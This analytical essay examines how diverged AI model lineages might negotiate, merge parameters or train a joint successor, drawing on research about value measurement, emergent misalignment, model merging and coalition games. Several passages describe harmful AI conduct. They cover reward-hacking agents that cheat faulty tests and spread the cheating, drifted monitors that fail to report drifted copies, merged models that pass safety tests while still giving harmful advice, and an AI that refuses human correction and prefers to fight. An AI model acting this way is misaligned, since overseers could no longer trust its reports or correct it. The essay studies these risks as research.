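In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested the sizes in another way. They wrote seven versions of each of 100 outcomes, ordered from least to most attractive, and had models compare every version with 30 other outcomes. A coherent model should choose a more attractive version at least as often as a less attractive one. GPT-5.4 passed in 41 percent of the comparisons, or 59 percent when it reasoned first. The test is strict, since even one small drop from one version to the next counts as a failure.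 The smaller GPT-5.4 Mini did better than the full model, so coherence didn't simply grow with capability.

In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) found that consistency did grow with capability. They made 20 models carry out the tasks the models chose, so each choice had a consequence. More capable models had stronger preferences and fewer cycles. The models tended to avoid long, tedious tasks and questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome. This finding and the previous one can both be true, because a model may rank different tasks consistently and still respond unevenly to a little more or less of the same thing.

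*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* tested whether such rankings motivate a model by telling models that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if their essay or translation won a competition. Judges preferred the work done for a high-ranked outcome to the work done for a low-ranked one 51 percent of the time, which is no better than chance. When a model was simply urged to try hard, judges preferred its work 77 percent of the time. A successor that maximized A's fitted utilities might therefore not pursue what A pursues.

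Asking A directly may be even less reliable. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) had four models make medical diagnoses and inferred from the decisions how each model weighed a missed illness against a false alarm. The inferred objectives matched 61 to 82 percent of a model's decisions, while the objectives the models reported matched only 24 to 60 percent. The method recovers only ratios, such as how much worse one error is than another, so it wouldn't give A and B a common scale.

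### Looking for values inside a network

All these methods rely on what a model says or does, and a lineage in a negotiation has reasons to mislead. B would prefer to examine A's activations, the numbers that A's network computes while it processes an input. Mazeika and colleagues trained simple linear formulas, called probes, to predict a model's fitted utilities from its activations. In larger models the probes predicted choices almost as well as the fitted utilities did, so the activations contain information about how the model ranks outcomes. But the probes learned from the model's own answers, so if A had lied when answering, B's probe could learn to predict the lies.

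Other researchers have looked for the parts of a network that shape its character. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) studies models that behave badly in general after training on one narrow fault, such as writing insecure code, and links this behavior to features inside the network that correspond to personas. Some of these models referred to a "bad boy" persona in their written reasoning. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), such training draws on structure already in the network. If drift usually works this way, old copies of the ancestor could help A and B decide where to look for changes in each other.

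An activation oracle is a model trained to read another model's activations and answer questions about them in words. Zhou and Rodolà (2026), in *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging*, tested oracles on models that had learned to conceal a secret word. The best one named the word 23.7 percent of the time on prompts where the word wasn't already apparent, though nobody had trained it for that task. B would need to learn far more than one word, because it would need to know how A would use resources in situations neither has met. None of these methods produces a goal in a form a successor could maximize.

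### Averaging the parameters of two networks

Engineers can combine networks without understanding what is in them. The simplest method is parameter averaging:

1. Fine-tune two copies of one model in different ways.
2. Choose mixing coefficients that add up to 1, such as 0.6 and 0.4.
3. For each parameter, multiply the first copy's value by 0.6 and the second's by 0.4, and add the results.
4. Put the new numbers into a network of the same shape.

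Suppose a parameter was 0.50 in the ancestor and is now 0.56 in A and 0.48 in B. In the merged model it becomes 0.528, which is the ancestor's value plus 60 percent of A's change and 40 percent of B's. The merged model needs no further training and is no larger or slower than either parent.

Averaging the weights of two networks works best when both are copies of one ancestor, and Song and Zheng (2026) explain why in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*. Reordering the units in a layer doesn't change what the network does, as long as their connections move with them. Even a layer of ten units has 3,628,800 equivalent arrangements. If two networks were trained separately, the seventh unit in one probably has a different role from the seventh unit in the other, so averaging them makes no sense. Copies of a trained ancestor start with each unit in the same role, and fine-tuning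 mostly preserves those roles.

The amount of drift also matters. Song and Zheng give a limit on how much worse an even average can be than its parents, which holds if the error changes smoothly and both parents are fully trained. The limit grows with the square of the distance between the parents' parameters, so it quadruples if A and B drift twice as far apart. Lineages that diverged only recently are therefore the easiest to merge.

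Two networks can't always be combined by averaging, even if they started from the same parameters. In *LEMUR* (2026), researchers trained two controllers for a simulated running robot from the same initial parameters. One controller's teacher weighted two objectives 60-40, and the other's weighted them 40-60. Although the teachers' preferences were nearly the same, averaging the controllers didn't give the teachers an adequate compromise.

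Parameter averaging of language models grew out of model soups, a 2022 technique that averages several fine-tuned versions of one model to improve its accuracy. Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, applied it to models trained for different aims. They trained one copy of a Llama model to write complete news summaries and another to write factually accurate ones, then averaged the two. By varying the mixing coefficients, they got a range of compromises about as good as those from training on a weighted sum of the two rewards (the scores that training is meant to raise). Averaging took only two training runs, while the weighted sum takes a new run for every compromise.

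### Mixing coefficients and bargaining weights

Rame and colleagues also prove that averaging comes close to the best possible compromises in a simplified mathematical case. In a version with one parameter, the mixing coefficients match the bargaining weights if each reward falls by the square of the distance from its best value. Suppose A's reward is highest at 0 and B's is highest at 10. A successor with bargaining weights of 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B would set the parameter to 4, which is also the 60-40 average of 0 and 10.

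Now suppose A's losses are four times as steep. The successor would set the parameter to about 1.4, but the 60-40 average is still 4, because averaging doesn't account for how much each party loses by moving. A mixture of about 86-14 would give the right answer, but A and B could find it only by calculating or testing.

In real networks the gap can be much wider. A weighted sum would keep the value c that both lineages inherited and scale down the rest. Zhou and Rodolà ran an experiment that resembles this case. They started with a model that had learned to give bad medical advice and had become misaligned in general. They averaged it either with a model trained on risky financial advice, which had the same general misalignment, or with a harmless one. The table gives the share of the general misalignment that survived in a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters:

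| Partner's share of the mixture | Partner also misaligned | Partner harmless |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 89% | 78% |
| 20% | 91% | 62% |
| 30% | 83% | 37% |
| 40% | 96% | 10% |
| 50% | 95% | 1% |

The merged model kept almost all of the disposition its parents shared, as the weighted sum would suggest, but lost most of the one that only one parent had. Although the misaligned parent made up 60 percent of the mixture, the merged model showed only 10 percent of that parent's general misalignment and 37 percent of its tendency to give bad medical advice. If A's and B's own projects depend on unshared dispositions like this, a 60-40 average could leave little of A's project and nothing of B's.

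Because the general misbehavior fades first, a merged model may pass a broad safety test and still give harmful medical advice.

Merging can also damage safety behavior directly. In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned one copy of a small Gemma model to grade how harmful a request is and another to refuse harmful requests. The first graded 77 percent of requests correctly, and the second refused 88 percent of attempts to trick it. They merged the two in equal parts using four methods. The merged models still refused 81 to 85 percent of the attempts, but none graded more than 13 percent of requests correctly.

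The two sets of changes barely conflicted. But training for refusal had moved the parameters four to five times as far in each layer, and the larger changes dominated. A lineage might be able to exploit this by training longer before an "equal" merger to make its changes larger. However, cutting the refusal training to the same number of examples didn't restore a good balance. The study also covers only one small model and one pair of skills.

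Other combinations have worked better. *Mix Data or Merge Models?* (Yang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) compared twelve ways of merging models with three ways of mixing their training data for making one model helpful, honest and harmless. Merging generally did better, and the paper's own refined merging method beat data mixing by 2 to 5 percent. The method in *Iterative Foundation Model Fine-Tuning on Multiple Rewards* (2025) repeatedly averages the specialists during training and restarts each from the average, which keeps them from drifting far apart. A and B would have had to start using this method before they diverged.

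Parties can also combine models' behavior instead of their parameters. In *SMOPD* (2026), a single model learns from several teachers, each trained to prioritize a different reward. This worked better than training on a combined score, even when helpfulness and harmlessness conflicted. The method in *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) lets a user adjust the mixture while the model is running, and raising one objective's coefficient consistently improved that objective's score.

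### Who chooses the mixture and who can check it

In all these experiments, researchers or users chose the mixture. With rewarded soups, a user tries many coefficients and keeps the mixture that scores best. A and B don't share a score, but each average takes little compute to make, so they could produce a hundred candidate successors, test them all and negotiate over which to adopt. Under Nash's rule, each would need to estimate only how much it gained from each candidate, without writing down a utility function for everything it cares about, though each would still be tempted to misreport its gains.

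The arithmetic of parameter averaging is unusually easy to verify, because B can recompute every number in the successor if it has both parents' files. But B would have to give A a complete copy of itself, which A could search for weaknesses. B also couldn't learn from the arithmetic how much the successor cares about B's project, so Barnett had good reason to doubt that combining parameters reliably combines two agents' values.

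### Training a successor on a written compromise

In the exchange with Barnett, Dai also mentioned that two models could be merged by training a new one with their combined data, algorithms and computing power. A and B could write down their compromise, agree on how it applies to thousands of example cases, and train a copy of their ancestor on the answers. Neither would have to extract values from its own network, and both could read the written compromise.

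Mazeika and colleagues did something similar on a small scale. They used United States census data to create profiles of citizens, simulated an assembly of them, and collected its preferences. Then they changed a model's utilities to match. The model became less politically biased, and the change carried over to scenarios it hadn't seen. But the simulated citizens had no stake in the result and couldn't try to manipulate the training.

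Joint training can also produce abilities that averaging can't. Zhou and Rodolà's best oracle was trained on two tasks together. Oracles trained on only one of the tasks found the secret word at most 9.5 percent of the time, and no average of those oracles did better than 12.6 percent. If a successor has to understand both projects well enough to spot new joint ones, A and B may need to train it on both from the start.

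The successor might still misread the compromise. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked models to put numbers on preferences people had expressed in ordinary language. If someone would pay 30 for one item and 20 for another, they should pay 10 to exchange the second for the first. The models' numbers broke rules of this kind so often that no single utility function could reproduce them. The successor could likewise interpret an instruction to care somewhat more about A's project differently in different decisions.

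Exact numbers don't fully solve this. When Yamin and colleagues told models how to weigh one medical error against another, the models usually moved in the right direction, but often too far or not far enough. GPT-5 moved the wrong way in an eighth of the settings when it used extended reasoning, and in a quarter when it used minimal reasoning. Training might work better than these prompted instructions.

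Training also gives the parties a way to cheat, because examples can change behavior they don't appear to cover, as Kaplan's medical advice did. Each party may also favor data that preserves its own self-description, as Hao and Ho's variants did. B could insist on reviewing every example and could keep some test cases secret until training was over, but those tests would cover only situations B had thought of.

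## Whether a merger would make the population act as one again

If the training works, the successor will care about both projects as much as A and B agreed it should. It will run in many copies, as their ancestor did before the split. The ancestor's copies could work together because they had no reason to deceive or fight one another. Whether the successor's copies can do the same depends on what acting as one requires.

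### Shared values, a common policy and peace

In the strictest sense, a population of AIs is united if every copy has the same values. In a looser sense, it is united if the copies follow a common policy, a plan that determines what each copy does in its situation, whatever the copies want. In the loosest sense, it is united if the copies are at peace, meaning they don't fight.

Shared values don't guarantee a common policy. Hammond and colleagues call it miscoordination when agents with the same goal still fail to cooperate. Two copies that both want to keep a data center running might both repair the cooling and leave a power fault unattended. Values can also conflict even when they are worded the same way. If every copy wants its own process to keep running, two copies will compete for the last free chip. Some of Hao and Ho's variants identified with the currently running process, so many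 copies of such a variant could be rivals from the start.

A common policy also doesn't require one ordinary utility function. In *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers*, Dai (2008) noticed that two rational AIs might refuse to merge into any AI that is rational under standard decision theory, yet agree to merge into one that isn't. For example, A and B might both accept a successor that would rather draw lots for an indivisible data center than give it outright to either AI's project. An expected-utility maximizer would not have this preference, because it never strictly prefers a lottery to both of its possible results.

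The three kinds of settlement deliver different kinds of unity:

| | Shared values | Common policy | Peace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merger | Yes, until the successor's copies drift | Yes, if the copies can coordinate | Yes, among the parties that merged |
| Partition | Only within each lineage | No | While neither side gains by attacking |
| Treaty | Only within each lineage | On the matters it covers | While someone can enforce it |

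Dai's argument that a company staffed by copies could keep growing relies on the copies giving each other honest answers. Peace alone doesn't ensure this, because peaceful rivals still have secrets. Under a partition, A would gain by hiding from B that a site A wants to buy is unusually valuable. A common policy could require honesty, but someone would have to check the answers. Shared values avoid most of that checking, provided the copies care about the same outcomes rather than each caring about itself.

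### Three lineages, hold-outs and blocs

A popular model may have hundreds of descendants, and adding even a third lineage makes agreement much harder. Suppose this third lineage, C, has drifted from the same ancestor, and any two of the three can seize all 100 units without losing anything.

A and B agree to take 50 each and leave C nothing. C then offers A 55 and keeps 45, which is better for both A and C. B now has nothing, so it offers C an even split, and C accepts because 50 is more than 45. A is now left out and can make an offer of its own. An equal three-way split is also unstable, since any two lineages could take 50 each instead of 33.

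No division is safe from every such offer, because each pair would need to hold 100 units already. The three pairs' holdings would then add up to 300 units. That sum counts each lineage twice, so the lineages would need 150 units in total, and there are only 100. In game theory, the core is the set of divisions that no group can improve on by itself, and here it is empty.

Even when all three parties do best together, the core can be empty, meaning that no division is safe from a group that could do better by leaving. *On optimal partitions, individual values and cooperative games* (2015) gives an example in which any pair can secure three quarters of what the three can produce jointly. If the total is 100 units, each pair must receive at least 75, which would require 112.5 units in all. A safe division exists only if each pair can secure no more than two thirds of the total. If any pair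 is sure to win a war against the third party but the war destroys 20 units, the pair gets 80 and no division is safe. If the war destroys 40, the pair gets only 60, and an equal split is safe because it already gives each pair about 67.

Shared goals help more. Suppose the joint project yields 0.8 per unit to each of the three lineages, so spending all 100 units on it gives each of them 80. Two lineages that seized all the resources couldn't both get more than 80, however they spent them. Lineages that still have a lot in common may therefore be able to unite in large numbers instead of repeatedly changing partners, as lineages do when they only have a prize to divide.

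The result changes again when a party is indispensable. *Links Are Not Enough* (2026), which is about bargaining between countries, applies a classical theorem to contests that a group either wins or loses. The core (the set of stable divisions) is empty unless someone is indispensable, and then the indispensable parties get everything. Suppose A can win with either B or C, but B and C can't win without A. B and C will undercut each other until A has all 100 units. Real negotiations might still end in a division outside the core, because the theorem only shows which divisions are stable.

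If a merger needs every party, each has a reason to hold out. Suppose ten lineages would save 100 units by merging, but only if all ten join. Once nine have signed, the tenth can demand nearly all the savings, so everyone wants to sign last. The other nine might prefer to merge without the tenth, if they can. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) contrasts ordinary bargaining, where everyone has to agree, with cases where some players can cooperate and ignore the rest. Whether a smaller group can do better alone depends on how the outsiders respond, and a threat from them may stop the group from forming.

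Distrust can also keep a group of three intact. *Power Consolidation* (Polborn and Polborn, 2025) describes an earlier model in which the stronger side always wins. Suppose the strengths of A, B and C are 40, 35 and 25. B and C could eliminate A, but then B would eliminate C, so C refuses to join. The weaker member of any other pair refuses for the same reason, and all three survive.

If B and C could merge permanently, this protection would disappear, because C would have nothing to fear from B and together they would outnumber A 60 to 40. Better ways of making binding agreements could therefore bring peace to two lineages while endangering a third.

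In Polborn and Polborn's own model, the weaker side sometimes wins, and most groups of three are unstable. Suppose each side's chance of winning is proportional to the square of its strength. If A and B attack C, they win 90 percent of the time. If they do, A then attacks B and wins 57 percent of those fights. B therefore has a 39 percent chance of ending up with everything, and otherwise it gets nothing. B expects A to turn on it but joins the attack on C anyway, because peace would give it only 35 percent of the resources.

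If each merger needs the trusted third party that Dai described in 2008, a series of mergers could also stall before producing a single agent. Eight lineages could become four blocs and then two, with other blocs serving as third parties, but no third party would remain for the last merger. The process might stop at three blocs, because the third would have little reason to certify a merger that left it outnumbered two to one. Secure joint construction would avoid this problem because it needs no third party. If that is impossible, the result could be two large blocs in the same position as A and B, with much more at stake.

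### Drift after the merger

A completed merger wouldn't stop drift. The successor's copies would do different jobs, and if they learned from those jobs, they would diverge as A and B did. The successor has a reason to prevent this, because a copy that stops valuing the compromise is bad by the successor's own values. It could forbid its copies to learn, or regularly compare them with a stored original and reset any that had changed. It could also have them share every update, but then the whole population might drift together from what A and B agreed to.

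The alternative is to let the copies drift and merge them again from time to time. In the earlier illustration, a merger used 10 units and saved 3 a year. If the copies needed a new merger every three years, each one would use 10 units and save only 9. Preventing drift for 2 units a year would be better, but no one knows how to do that without losing the benefits of learning.

Repeated merging also creates a bad incentive. Suppose two branches of the successor, X and Y, have drifted apart and expect to merge again soon. Each controls 50 units. Either can spend 10 on weapons that raise its strength from 50 to 75, and the next successor will divide what is left in proportion to strength.

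| | Y doesn't arm | Y arms |
|---|---|---|
| X doesn't arm | X 50, Y 50 | X 36, Y 54 |
| X arms | X 54, Y 36 | X 40, Y 40 |

Each branch gains 4 by arming, whatever the other does, so both arm and each ends up with 40 instead of 50. This incentive appears only once their values have drifted apart. If X and Y still had the same values, neither would care which of them held more, and weapons would be a waste.

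The same rule rewards further drift. A branch that stops funding A's and B's projects and reinvests everything will be larger by the next merger than one that honors the compromise, so its new priorities will count for more. X and Y could avoid this by fixing the shares for all future mergers in advance. But a branch that had grown much stronger would then have to keep a promise it made when it was weak, which is Powell's problem again.

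Competition between copies could have this effect even if no copy planned it. Mohseni models AI variants that grow in proportion to the resources they keep. If loyal copies give 30 percent of their resources to the agreed projects and drifted copies give nothing, the drifted copies spread unless penalties take at least 30 percent of their resources on average. If monitors catch half of the drifted copies and confiscate everything they have, the drifted copies lose 50 percent on average and die out.

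That changes if the monitors come from the same population, because drifted monitors don't report drifted copies. In this example, once more than 40 percent of the population has drifted, the expected loss falls below 30 percent and the drifted copies take over. Mohseni recommends drawing monitors from outside the population. If everyone has merged, there may be no outsiders able to monitor the successor, though it could keep some unaltered copies of itself as monitors.

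Unaltered copies may still change their behavior. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems with one faulty test, which they could pass only by cheating, though the instructions forbade it. Most of the agents ran the same OpenAI model, and nobody changed its parameters. Only 7 percent cheated when working alone, but 94 percent did after seeing a teammate's cheat that the system had accepted.

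Vaid planted one cheater in each network of 256 agents, where each agent could see the work of six neighbors. The share of agents cheating rose from 11 to 30 percent over three more rounds, but only to 12 percent when honest agents posted warnings. In a separate experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the rejected work cheated too. A successor's monitors could similarly spread a violation they had caught if they left it visible.

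When the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents obeyed the rule. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat did cheat more on a new problem within the same conversation, but the difference largely disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only written notes. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. The experiments show that identical models can stop following a common policy, but they don't show that the models' values changed.

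Copies of a successor built on Critch's formula can also disagree because their priorities shift with what they observe. In the chip example, A's weight fell from 0.6 to 0.27 after one successful test. A copy that hadn't received the result would still use 0.6. The two copies would use the same unit of resources differently, although both were following the policy their makers had signed. They could fix this by sharing their observations.

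After a second successful test, A's weight was below 0.09 and A had reason to regret the deal. That regret is harmless if A no longer exists, but it could reopen the dispute if someone had kept a copy of A or if a branch of the successor drifted back toward A's values. A could have guarded against this by insisting at the start that its weight never fall to 0.2 or below, which would have kept the successor on the joint project. But A expected to win the bet, so it would have believed it was giving up something valuable by insisting on that limit.

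### AIs that accept correction

Some AIs might be unable to merge. *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost* gives the example of an AI that accepts human correction and one that doesn't.

Suppose A accepts human correction and B doesn't, and they are considering a successor that would spend 58 units on A's project and 42 on B's. If people can shut the successor down, and B sees a 30 percent chance that they will do so before its project gets anything, the deal is worth 29.4 units to B. B would rather fight, because it expects to get 32 units that way. If nobody can shut the successor down, A has put its resources beyond human control, which an AI that accepts correction shouldn't do. A and B could agree to let people stop only the spending on A's project, but that would be close to a partition.

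A's overseers could take part in the talks and approve the merger themselves. This would remove the contradiction, but they would have to understand the successor well enough to judge it, and might have to decide quickly.

The disadvantage of staying out may also be small. Suppose AIs that refuse correction hold 10 percent of all resources, and AIs that accept it hold the rest. If merging raised the first group's growth from 10 to 12 percent a year while the others stayed at 10, the first group would take about 120 years to catch up. If merging doubled its growth rate, it would take about 25. The majority also wouldn't have to outgrow the merged group, because it could use its greater resources to restrain that group. This is reassuring only while the majority stays united and the smaller group can't win with a surprise attack.

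### People outside the deal

A merger between two AIs, A and B, protects the parties to it. A and B can leave out people who aren't parties, just as they can leave out a third party, C. Hanson hoped that people could live off their property under the robots' own law. If A and B remain separate, each has its own reason to maintain property law, which may also protect people, but a merged successor with no rivals would have no such reason.

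People would also lose the benefit of competition between AIs. An AI that cares nothing for people won't pay more for their help than the help adds to its output, but Mohseni finds that competition can push people's share up toward that limit. A merged successor would have no rival to outbid, so it may pay only enough to keep people working. People would do worse still if several groups competed to supply the same thing, because each would get only what it could expect without a deal.

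Partition doesn't necessarily protect outsiders either. In the late nineteenth century, European powers that remained rivals divided most of Africa among themselves without the consent of the people who lived there.

People could still benefit from a merger if one of the parties cared about them, though the merger might dilute that concern. Suppose that, on a common scale, A gives 90 percent of its weight to human welfare and B gives none. A successor with bargaining weights of 0.6 and 0.4 would give it 54 percent. Mohseni proves that once an AI no longer needs people, the weight required to keep them as well off as before AI approaches 100 percent as its capability grows, if its other goals can always use more resources. (The exact percentages depend on how one measures human welfare against the AI's goals.)

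People are likely to do better if both lineages inherited the same concern for them from their ancestor, because a shared value keeps its full weight in the combined function. Even then, people might get nothing. In the earlier example, the inherited goal got nothing once a unit of resources could do enough for A's new project.
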